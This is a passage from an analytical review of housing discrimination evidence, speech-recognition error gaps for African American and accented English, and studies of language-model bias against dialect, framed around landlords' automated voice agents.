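None of the appointment gaps was statistically significant, even at the study's lenient threshold of 90% confidence. Clear differences appeared later, when agents told Black renters about 11.4% fewer homes than equally qualified white renters and showed them 4.2% fewer. Agents told Hispanic renters about 12.5% fewer homes and Asian renters about 9.8% fewer. They were also more likely to ask Black testers about their credit, as in the Philadelphia calls, and more likely to tell white testers that the deposit was negotiable.

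An auditor who checked only whether a voice agent books tours for everyone would miss gaps of this kind, which make up most of what HUD found.

Agents can produce these gaps without disliking anyone. Oh and Yinger review studies that used HUD's data to look for causes, and the strongest results point to statistical discrimination, in which agents use race to guess whether a deal will go through. For example, agents worked harder to sell expensive homes to white customers, but not to Black customers. Other results, such as more discrimination by older agents, fit prejudice, and some studies contradict each other.

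### Bavan's null result

Critics, including Baugh and Massey, objected that paired tests leave out the worst landlords, who recognise Black callers by voice and turn them away before they can visit. Bavan, a HUD analyst, checked this objection against the 2000 study's records of testers' calls. White testers got an appointment 97.45% of the time, Black testers 96.73% and Hispanic testers 98.33%. Race had no significant effect in a regression that controlled for sex and age.

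The estimated odds ratio for Black callers is 0.734, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.483 to 1.116. This is a 27% drop in the odds of getting an appointment, but a drop of less than one percentage point in the success rate. Bavan incorrectly describes the drop in odds as Black callers being 27% less likely to get an appointment. The p-value of 0.148 means that if race made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time. Bavan misreads it as an 85% chance that the gap is random.

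The confidence interval is more useful. It implies that between about 2.3% and 5.1% of Black testers' calls would end without an appointment, against roughly 2.6% for white testers. Agents may therefore have refused Black callers twice as often, but the data rule out, for these testers and on average, a gap close to the 41 percentage points that Baugh found in Woodside.

One reason to be careful with the result is that HUD classified the testers by race, not by how they spoke. Bavan points out that the testers were probably better educated than many renters, and that HUD required the Hispanic testers to have no trouble communicating in English. Many of the minority testers may therefore have sounded like the white testers.

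Bavan also dropped 42 rental cases and 164 sales cases in which the last call ended without an appointment but an earlier record showed one. Another 101 failures were reclassified as successes because a sample of the files suggested that most of those testers hadn't needed an appointment. In total, Bavan removed or reclassified 307 recorded failures, while the percentages imply that only about 117 remained in the analysis. Each decision is defensible, but Bavan doesn't report how the 307 divided by race. The sales cases are the most worrying. Bavan suggests that some of those testers made a casual appointment and then couldn't get a second one without a lender's approval. In the 2012 study, an agent refused to meet a Black tester until she had talked to a lender, but didn't require this of the tester's white partner.

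Bavan measured one outcome, and only on the last call. A tester who called five times before anyone answered counts the same as one who got through at once. This leaves out much of what happened in Philadelphia, where Black callers had more trouble reaching an agent at all. It also leaves out what agents offered after the appointment, where the 2012 study found most of the discrimination.

### Reconciling the national and city results

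The 2012 study largely confirms Bavan. It compared appointments within pairs, as Bavan had recommended, and found a net gap of 0.4 points for Black renters. Pitingolo and Ross conclude that phone screening is not a major source of error in HUD's figures, which seems right for testers like HUD's.

The city studies instead measured what happens to people who speak in particular ways. The best evidence that this explains the difference comes from the 2012 study, which was the first national study to check whether agents could tell a tester's race. Baugh was on its panel of advisers. Three coders judged each tester's race from their name and a recording of their speech, which is roughly the information an agent has over the phone. Black and Asian renters whose race the coders could readily identify were significantly more likely to be denied an appointment than minority renters whom the coders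 took for white.

This supports Baugh, with some reservations. The coders had both the name and the voice, so the result can't separate their effects, and some testers had made contact by email. Being identifiable made a refusal more likely, but refusals were rare. In about 1% of the 2,009 tests with Black and white pairs, or around 20 tests, only the white tester got an appointment.

Part of the remaining difference comes from how the studies counted. In the Bay Area and Philadelphia, even the white-sounding callers often failed, with success rates between 58% and 76%. HUD's testers succeeded 97% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap. Their rate was higher partly because Bavan left out calls that nobody answered. For many of the rentals, a white staff member had also already called to ask whether visitors needed an appointment, which would have removed some dead listings.

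Geography explains some of the difference too, since HUD's figures average over whole metropolitan areas and Baugh's gaps varied from town to town. Pitingolo and Ross reweighted the 2012 tests to match where homes had come up for rent, and the results barely changed. But the smallest areas they could use have at least 100,000 residents, so a town the size of Woodside would be combined with its neighbors. Reweighting also can't account for landlords who avoid advertising citywide.

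The studies' dates explain at most part of the difference in their results. Baugh's calls came a decade before HUD's, but the Philadelphia students made theirs only a year before the 2000 study.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible if callers lose appointments mostly because of how they speak, and HUD's testers mostly didn't speak that way. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly by sending HUD-style pairs who differ in dialect to a national sample of landlords. HUD's results count against the stronger claim that landlords across the country routinely turn Black callers away at the first call. The total amount of phone screening depends on how many renters sound like Baugh's guises or the Philadelphia callers, which none of these studies measured.

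### The written counterpart

Email avoids some of these problems. Researchers can attach a name to a message at random, which they can't do with a tester's race, and they can send thousands of messages cheaply, but they usually see only the first reply. J-PAL describes an experiment that sent 25,428 fictional enquiries to property managers in the 50 largest US rental markets. The managers answered 60% of the enquiries sent under white names. The rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for Black names and 2.8 points lower for Hispanic names.

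The gaps differed widely between cities. In Chicago the gap for Black names was 20.2 points, and in Louisville the gap for Hispanic names was 13.7. In some cities landlords treated Black renters much worse than Hispanic renters, and in others they did the reverse.

The gap for Black names is far larger than the appointment gap in HUD's 2012 tests. The researchers chose names that people strongly associate with one group, so nearly every manager could guess the renter's race. Some of HUD's testers, by contrast, passed for white. Ignoring an email is also easier than refusing someone on the phone. An automated leasing agent that answers every message would close this gap, though it could still offer some renters less than others.

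The researchers also looked up who moved in. When a manager had ignored the Black or Hispanic enquirer, the next tenant was 17.3% less likely to be Black or Hispanic. This is a correlation, and such managers may have had fewer minority applicants, but it suggests that a missing reply can affect who gets the home.

### Funding for testing in 2025 and 2026

The 1977 study helped persuade Congress to pay for more testing. In 1987 Congress created the Fair Housing Initiatives Program, through which HUD gives grants to private groups that investigate discrimination. These grants support testing to gather evidence, and over the past two years the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to cut or redirect them.

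A letter to HUD from members of Congress who oppose the changes, published by the Office of Rep. Al Green (2026), gives this account of the programme's funding. In 2025 HUD tried to terminate existing grants, and a federal judge blocked the terminations. HUD then held back the programme's 2024 money, and a judge rejected its argument that no court could make it pay. The White House requested no money for 2026, but Congress funded the programme with bipartisan support. The budget office released the 2025 money only in November 2025, and the 2026 money in late July 2026.

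On July 2, 2026, HUD published new rules for the grants. It had typically made more than 100 awards of between $75,000 and $425,000. Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups* that HUD now planned to put $46 million of the $56 million for 2025 into five grants, including $25 million for a law school. The other $10 million could go to a state or local agency. For the 2026 money, HUD excluded any group that had received a grant from the 2023 or 2024 budgets. Herron and Allard (2026) reported in *HUD's new rule threatens Indiana's only fair housing nonprofit* that the Indiana group would close if a lawsuit against the change failed.

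HUD argued that it was modernising the programme and opening it to more applicants. On August 26 Judge Myong Joun in Boston blocked the plan, finding that HUD had given no reasoned explanation for it. Glover (2026), writing for the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the plaintiffs, said in *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* that the plan would have defunded more than 100 local groups. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia had sued separately in California over enforcement funding. Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes* reports that they have agreed to drop that suit.

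The court ordered HUD to spend the 2025 money the same way it had spent the previous year's. When the members of Congress wrote on September 1, they knew of no steps HUD had taken to comply, and HUD had suggested that it would appeal. They also asked HUD to withdraw the 2026 rules. The groups waiting for this money handle about three-quarters of US housing discrimination complaints, and they already have the people and the training to test a landlord's voice agent by calling it.

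## Speech recognition errors by dialect

The agents in the telephone studies understood their callers but treated some of them worse. Speech recognition software can fail callers before that point, by getting their words wrong. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happened with the commercial services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection, and were recorded in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. The interviews with white speakers came from a similar collection made in California.

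Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. This left 2,141 snippets per group, or 19.8 hours of audio in total. They compared each machine transcript with a human one. The average word error rate, roughly the share of words the software got wrong, was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five services made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. The average error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%.

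Those averages understate the difference for anyone who needs a usable transcript. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers' snippets were useless, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

The services made more errors on people who used more features of African American English, so race alone didn't predict the errors. The median error rate for Black speakers was 20% in Rochester, about the same as for white speakers in Sacramento (18%), but it was 31% in Washington and 38% in Princeville. Koenecke and colleagues counted dialect features in 50 snippets of Black speakers from each of these three sites and found about 5 per 100 words in Rochester, 9 in Washington and 19 in Princeville.

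### Sixteen recognisers, 2021 to 2025

Developers have since trained much larger models on much more audio, but Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues reported in *Connecting the Dots* (October 2026) that the gap hasn't reliably closed. They ran 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, by companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, on eight datasets drawn from four collections of accented English. None of the developers had used these collections to test their own systems.

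Each dataset includes a standard accent, which is mainstream US English in seven of them and southern British English in the other. For each system, Metzger and colleagues subtracted the error rate on the standard accent from the error rate on whichever accent in that dataset had the highest average. Then they checked whether this gap was smaller for systems released later.

The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English. The gap fell significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of them, the British and Irish dataset, it widened again over the last few releases, and with the newest system, from Meta, it was back at the four-year average. In the other, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

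New systems sometimes did worse than older ones, and the setbacks were usually larger for minority accents. In the most extreme case, the error rate on short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a language of Uganda, rose by 65 points between OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 and the next system in the series, Meta's MMS. A system from NVIDIA that topped a public leaderboard in 2025 transcribed one Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say". Developers could easily miss such errors because only 12 of the 61 tests of English in their technical reports took any account of accent, and only OpenAI's report for Whisper included CORAAL.

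The result has several limitations. The comparison uses the worst accent in each dataset, so the gaps are larger than they would be for a typical accent. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a slow decline could easily go unnoticed. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, so its poor English isn't very surprising. In one small dataset, the standard accent is a single recording of one of the researchers. Most importantly for US housing, none of the eight datasets contains African American English, so the comparison doesn't show what has happened to the gap between Black and white Americans. It does show that a buyer can't assume a newer recogniser is better for a given accent.

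### Fewer errors and a larger gap

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, have more recent figures on that. In April 2026 they published tests of nine recognisers that anyone can download. One of their datasets was Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta of about 26,470 recordings of US speakers. They describe the speakers as all reading the same prompted sentences, so differences in wording shouldn't affect the results. The gaps and ratios here are calculated from their error rates:

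| Recogniser | All speakers | White | Black | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 32.2% | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 8.8% | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.8% | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 5.9% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
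| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.6% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 9.0% | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups with every recogniser. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from Alibaba, was the most accurate overall, but it made three times as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers. Whisper-large-v3 made more errors overall, but its error rates for the two groups differed by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

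Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers are close because it does badly on white speakers, and that doesn't make it the fair choice. Its error rate for Asian speakers is only 3.3%. Ginjala and colleagues measure fairness by dividing the highest group's error rate by the lowest group's, and Whisper (3.13) does slightly worse than Qwen (3.03). Qwen also transcribes Black callers more accurately, with 8.5% of words wrong instead of 10.2%. But if a Black caller is competing with a white caller for a flat, Qwen puts the Black caller at a greater disadvantage. Whether the accuracy for Black callers or the gap between Black and white callers matters more depends on whether the agent is allocating something scarce. A buyer who looks only at the overall error rate won't see these differences between groups.

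As model size increased, the gap shrank from 8.1 points to 0.8 across the three sizes of Whisper and from 8.0 to 5.7 across the two sizes of Qwen, but it grew for IBM's Granite.

The large version of Whisper also did worse than the small one on Indian-accented recordings from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection, with an error rate of 19.0% against 17.6%. Half of the large version's errors were words that nobody had said. It transcribed one sentence about an officer called Boyd as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 7.8% on the same accent. When Ginjala and colleagues added background noise, this rose to 11.3%, while its error rate on Canadian speakers fell slightly. People ring landlords from noisy places such as buses and kitchens, so tests on clean recordings can understate the errors they face.

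Speech read from prompts is also much easier to transcribe than conversation. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested recognisers on patients talking with home-care nurses. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review, reports that Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients in that study.

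### Tape recorders and microphones

Comparing two groups of speakers usually also means comparing two sets of recordings, which may differ in quality. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) raise this objection to earlier work on CORAAL in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. CORAAL's interviewers used whatever equipment they had, which was a tape recorder in Princeville and, more than ten years later, a professional digital recorder in Rochester.

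Li and colleagues ran Whisper large-v2 on the Princeville interviews and got a word error rate of 56%, about double the rate for two sites in Georgia. They then tested 316 utterances from a documentary in which Princeville residents talk about everyday topics, recorded with professional equipment, and got an error rate of 29%.

So bad audio may explain about half of Princeville's errors. That is probably an upper limit, since people may speak more carefully to a film crew, and editors tend to keep the clearest passages. Li and colleagues also trained small language models on the written transcripts from each site and tested how well each model predicted the text from the others. Most of the models did worst on Princeville, a difference that has nothing to do with audio. The researchers conclude that both recording quality and dialect contribute to the errors.

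Differences in recording equipment weaken the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues. The site with the most dialect features used a tape recorder, while the site with the fewest had good digital equipment, so the study can't separate the effects of dialect and equipment. The study also compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had both happened to say, and found an equally large gap. This rules out differences in wording as the cause, but not differences in microphones.

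The gap is smaller but still present in a study that controls for recording conditions. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 speakers from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups, who were recorded under the same conditions reading words in the frame "write ___ today". Averaged over services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM as they stood in 2022, the error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Chicano speakers. IBM's service had no gap between African American and white speakers.

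The 5-point gap is much smaller than the 16-point gap from 2020, but it comes from only sixteen people reading a word list, and a word list leaves out most of what makes a dialect different. The Fair-Speech figures are better evidence because the dataset is large and comes from a single collection effort, although the speakers recorded themselves on mobile devices that may have varied by group. The gap for Black speakers is real, but its size in ordinary conversation is uncertain because the studies of conversation used uneven recordings.

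### Vowels, consonants and missing verbs

Older speech recognisers combined an acoustic model, which matched sounds to speech units, with a language model, which estimated which words were likely to come next. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers to the acoustic models. At least 98% of the words that either group used were in the services' vocabularies, so unfamiliar words couldn't be the cause. The Black speakers' sentences were also slightly easier for publicly available language models to predict, probably because those speakers used fewer distinct words.

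Those language models did predict particular constructions poorly. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model rates as plausible at each point, so a high value means a poor prediction. GPT-2 gave "he's a pastor" a perplexity of 67 and "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305.

To find which sounds cause errors, Scott and colleagues marked eleven pronunciation features in their recordings and counted how often each coincided with an error. The two vowel patterns that stood out for African American speakers were pronouncing *cot* and *caught* with different vowels, which many Americans don't do, and pronouncing *pin* and *pen* alike. The services wrote "cot" for *caught* and "pen" for *pin*. The counts don't support Scott and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of variation is the main cause of the gap. Apple's service made 1,854 errors on African American speakers, only ten of which coincided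 with either vowel pattern, and 1,218 errors on white speakers, six of which did. The two patterns show how an accent can produce a wrong word, but they account for almost none of the difference of more than 600 errors.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, November 2026) measures the effects of pronunciation and grammar separately, using one feature of each in 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers. The pronunciation feature was dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in *tes* for *test*. The grammatical feature was leaving out *is* or *are*, as in *she happy*. Mojarad and Tang ran five recognisers and compared utterances with and without each feature, using a separate baseline for each speaker where the data allowed. These baselines remove much of the effect of recording quality, because a speaker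 with a bad microphone has it in every utterance.

In utterances without any consonant clusters, a missing *is* or *are* raised the word error rate by 9.7 to 13.6 points, depending on the recogniser. Dropping a consonant raised it by at most about 3 points, and for four of the five recognisers this effect disappeared when Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance only once. Dropped consonants mainly caused errors in the words they were dropped from. When both features occurred together, their effects added up without amplifying each other. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce either effect.

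This seems to contradict Koenecke and colleagues, who blamed sound rather than grammar, but both findings can be true. Speakers drop consonants much more often than they leave out *is*, so pronunciation could account for most errors even if a missing verb causes more of them each time. Mojarad and Tang's sample contains only utterances with at least one of the two sites, so it can't show how much each contributes to errors overall.

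The sizes of both effects are also less certain than they appear. Mojarad and Tang used software to decide whether a speaker had dropped a consonant. It agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41% of the time, and the two humans agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Labels this noisy make an effect look smaller than it is. For the missing verb, a penalty of 10 to 14 points amounts to about one extra error in every seven to ten words. A recogniser that "corrects" *she happy* to *she's happy* would produce an error of that size without losing any meaning. Mojarad and Tang didn't check what the recognisers wrote where the verb was missing, but they found that other words in the same utterance were also less likely to be right, so such corrections can't fully explain the penalty. Their recognisers were small or old, with error rates between 28.5% and 56.4%.

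A test in which everyone reads the same prompts leaves out the grammar of African American English, so it may understate the gap in recognition errors on real calls.

### One misheard income

One misrecognised word can cause a voice agent to reject a qualified caller. Suppose a flat costs $1,300 a month and the landlord requires an income of three times the rent, or $46,800 a year. A caller who earns $50,000 tells the agent, "My income fifty thousand a year and I need to move on March first." The recogniser transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" and gets every other word right. This error rate of 7% (one word in 14) is lower than the average for Black speakers with the best recogniser in the table. But the language model receives an income of $15,000 and tells the caller that they don't qualify.

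If the recogniser had written "My income is fifty thousand a year and I need to move March first", it would have made two errors, an error rate of 14%, and the caller would have got a viewing. Nobody at the landlord's office would notice the mistake, because the log shows an applicant with an income of $15,000 and a correctly applied rule.

A call usually depends on several such details. If there are five (the income, the moving date, the number of bedrooms, a surname and a phone number), and each goes wrong as often as the average word, then with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rates at least one would be wrong in about 13% of white callers' calls and 36% of Black callers' calls. With Whisper-large-v3, the figures would be 39% and 42%. This calculation is rough, since errors tend to cluster in the same calls and numbers may be harder or easier to recognize than other words. But it shows how a gap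 of a few points in word error rate can become a much larger gap in the share of calls with a wrong detail.

Some errors matter less than the error rate implies. Li and colleagues point out that if a speaker stammers "on the on the rise" and a recogniser writes "on the rise", no meaning is lost, but the transcript is scored as having two errors in five words. They used software to rate how similar in meaning Whisper's transcripts were to human ones. Of 766 utterances with error rates above 80%, about a third still had at least moderate similarity. They suggest reporting similarity alongside the error rate. This makes sense for casual conversation, but a similarity score would probably rate "fifty thousand" and "fifteen thousand" as nearly the same.

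Errors of this kind have already distorted an automated assessment. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that scores how well tutors talk to their students. Black tutors showed higher-quality teaching talk than white tutors on human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared on machine transcripts because the recogniser made more errors on the Black tutors' speech and the scoring software then made more errors too. An employer comparing only the scores from machine transcripts would have seen nothing wrong, since the Black tutors did not score lower than the white tutors.

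### Repeating, changing voice and giving up

An agent that reads the income back lets the caller correct mistakes, but the callers whom the software misunderstands most will have to do this most often. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors left African American users feeling "othered", as if the technology were for someone else, and that these users changed how they spoke to get it to work.

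In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people, mostly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Latino speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. When voice technology failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the survey offered these options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 67% enunciated more. About a quarter of all participants imitated the assistant's way of speaking, and 22% asked someone else to use the technology for them. Half of the participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, stopped using the technology.

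Liang and Wassink didn't survey speakers of mainstream US English, who surely also repeat themselves to machines, so these percentages don't measure the extra burden. The participants weren't a random sample, and some of those in Atlanta came from a conference of Black engineers. The coping strategy "stop using technology" could mean abandoning one attempt or giving up for good.

In interviews, one Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." An Atlanta participant reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Many participants understood that developers hadn't designed the software for people like them but still blamed themselves. A participant in Tucson said they never thought something was wrong with the device and only wondered what they were doing wrong.

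People can type to a phone assistant if it fails to recognize their speech, but a renter who calls a building after hours may have no alternative to the voice agent. If they hang up after the third attempt, the landlord's records will look the same as if they had lost interest. Voicemail created the same gap in the evidence in Philadelphia, but a voice agent can create it without anyone deciding to ignore a caller.

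Three-quarters of the participants said they would give voice samples to improve recognition. More samples help, but they don't solve the problem. When Ezema and colleagues retrained their recogniser on Black speech, the bias shrank but didn't go away. Li and colleagues retrained Whisper on CORAAL and cut its average error rate on that collection from 34% to 27%. On the Princeville documentary, however, the retrained version had an error rate of 82%, compared with 29% for the original.

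## Language models' judgements of written dialect

Better speech recognition would prevent errors such as mishearing a caller's income. In a cascaded agent, however, it would also pass the caller's grammar intact to the language model, which could then treat them worse without hearing their voice. Rental agents in Philadelphia penalised grammar more than accent, and researchers can use text alone to test whether language models also penalise grammar.

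### The probability-ratio score

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the guise method, which linguists had long used on human listeners. They started with 2,019 tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had paired with translations into mainstream English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

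They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be". Then they recorded how probable the language model considered words such as *lazy* and *intelligent* as the next word. They never mentioned race. For each pair of tweets, they divided the word's probability after the African American version by its probability after the mainstream version and took the logarithm. The score for a word *x* is the average over all *n* pairs:

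q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(x | African American version) ÷ P(x | mainstream version)]

A positive score means that the model associates the word more with African American English than with mainstream English, a negative score means the opposite, and zero means no difference. The logarithm gives doubling and halving equal weight.

Suppose there are only two pairs and the word is *lazy*. In the first pair, its probability is 0.006 after the African American version and 0.003 after the mainstream one, so the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. In the second pair, the probabilities are 0.004 and 0.005, so the ratio is 0.8 and the logarithm is −0.22. The average logarithm is about 0.235, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.26. On average, the dialect makes *lazy* about 26% more likely. The score measures this relative difference, not how often the model would call someone lazy, and the word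 is still improbable after either version.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift these probabilities, so Hofmann and colleagues averaged over several prompts. They also tested a second set of tweets that weren't translations of each other, since real applicants don't say the same things, and got broadly consistent results. They tested twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models date from 2019 to 2023, and developers have since replaced them.

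### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from a series of studies, the first from 1933, in which Americans picked the five traits that best described an ethnic group. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with African American English included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. Participants in 1933 and 1951 had picked the same three for African Americans. The top adjectives for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when the prompt named Black people, but all negative when it contained only dialect.

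Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about the dialect's speakers are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is loose because the human participants described a named group, while the score picks out words that distinguish one dialect from another. A better benchmark would be people's ratings of the same tweets.

The models associated African American English most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and with entertainment. They associated it least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. The average score across all jobs was −0.046, so the dialect made the typical job only about 4% or 5% less likely. It mostly changed which jobs the models matched to the speakers.

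In the hypothetical criminal cases, the only evidence was one tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used mainstream English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of mainstream English users.

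Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors to check whether models judge any departure from standard English negatively. They found that such a general bias did not explain the results.

### Human feedback

Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to stop them producing racist text. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the five adjectives each model ranked highest on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). When the prompt named Black people, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

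Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence for it, because successive releases usually differ in more than one way.

Newer models show a similar split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes or no to questions about the writers of short texts. In one experiment only the writer's name changed, and in the other only the dialect. The figures are the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points:

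| Question about the writer | Black name instead of white name | African American instead of mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable and users of African American English as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that outsiders can most easily check, and perhaps overcorrected it. An employer who tested a screening tool by swapping names would miss a bias against African American English.

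The gap in professional tone is the largest but the least telling, because professional tone is partly a matter of convention. The gap in hireability is more worrying, because the models had little to judge except style. Törnberg used remarks such as "Routine suits me fine" and kept out anything relevant to the questions. But there were only 15 texts, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying nine grammatical features wherever they fitted. Few people use these features that consistently, and Hofmann and colleagues found that denser dialect triggers stronger stereotypes, so the gaps may be smaller for typical writing.

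### Replications and mixed results

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) is a small-scale attempt to replicate the 2024 study, using 15 pairs of sentences and three models. Asked to choose between software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked janitor for 14 of the 15 African American sentences and 8 of the mainstream ones. Llama 3.2 picked it for 3 African American sentences and 1 mainstream one, and Phi-4 Mini picked it for 2 in each dialect. Asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, all three models almost always answered no for both dialects.

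The adjective results therefore replicated better than the job results, and the result closest to the criminal cases didn't replicate. A test with 15 pairs could easily miss a modest effect. The pairs were also uneven. One "mainstream" sentence contains *ain't*, and some African American versions differ from the mainstream ones only by a dropped *g*.

Users who write in dialect don't always get worse service. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia and varied how the user made the request. The models refused less often when the request was in African American English than when the user wrote "I'm Black" in standard English. Answers to the dialect requests were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia text than answers to standard requests, but more negative on politics and religion. Only the request was in dialect, and it was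 a caricature that began with "Yo". The result still matters for voice agents, because a model can answer a speaker's question well while judging them negatively. The danger is greater when the agent's job includes assessing the caller.

### Judging two people at once

An agent that answers calls deals with one person at a time, but a landlord or employer may also use a language model to rank applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets in 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models rated each tweet first on its own and then next to its translation.

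The gap is measured as an effect size, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Values around 0.2 count as small and 0.8 as large. When the tweets were rated separately, the African American ones received worse ratings on almost every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. When they were rated side by side, the gaps usually grew. For DeepSeek-V3 they grew by 52% on average, and determination was the only one of the twelve traits without a substantial gap. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the increase.

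Comparing tweets that have the same meaning may also exaggerate the effect, because they differ only in dialect. Real applicants differ in income, experience and much else, which could outweigh dialect.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) also had models compare two writers. The study paired Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. Ten models then recommended, for example, which writer should visit the psychiatrists' stall at a careers fair and which the farmworkers'. The score runs from −1, if the model always goes against the stereotype, to 1, if it always follows it. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on questions about education, so it followed the stereotype about 19 times out of 20. Scores were that high partly because the models had to choose and could not call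 a tie.

The German results make it harder to attribute dialect bias entirely to American racism. They also confirm two findings from 2024: larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family, and standard text with random errors produced less bias than real dialect on every trait except friendliness.

Studies have found different effects from explicit labels. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models gave positive descriptions when the prompt named Black people. Bui and colleagues found that telling a model that a writer used dialect usually increased the bias, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side ratings. Naming a race is a different test from naming a dialect, and developers have probably worked harder to prevent bias when race is named. A voice agent that detects a caller's dialect and passes the label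 to its language model could therefore increase bias, even if the developer added the label to help.

### Attempts to remove the bias

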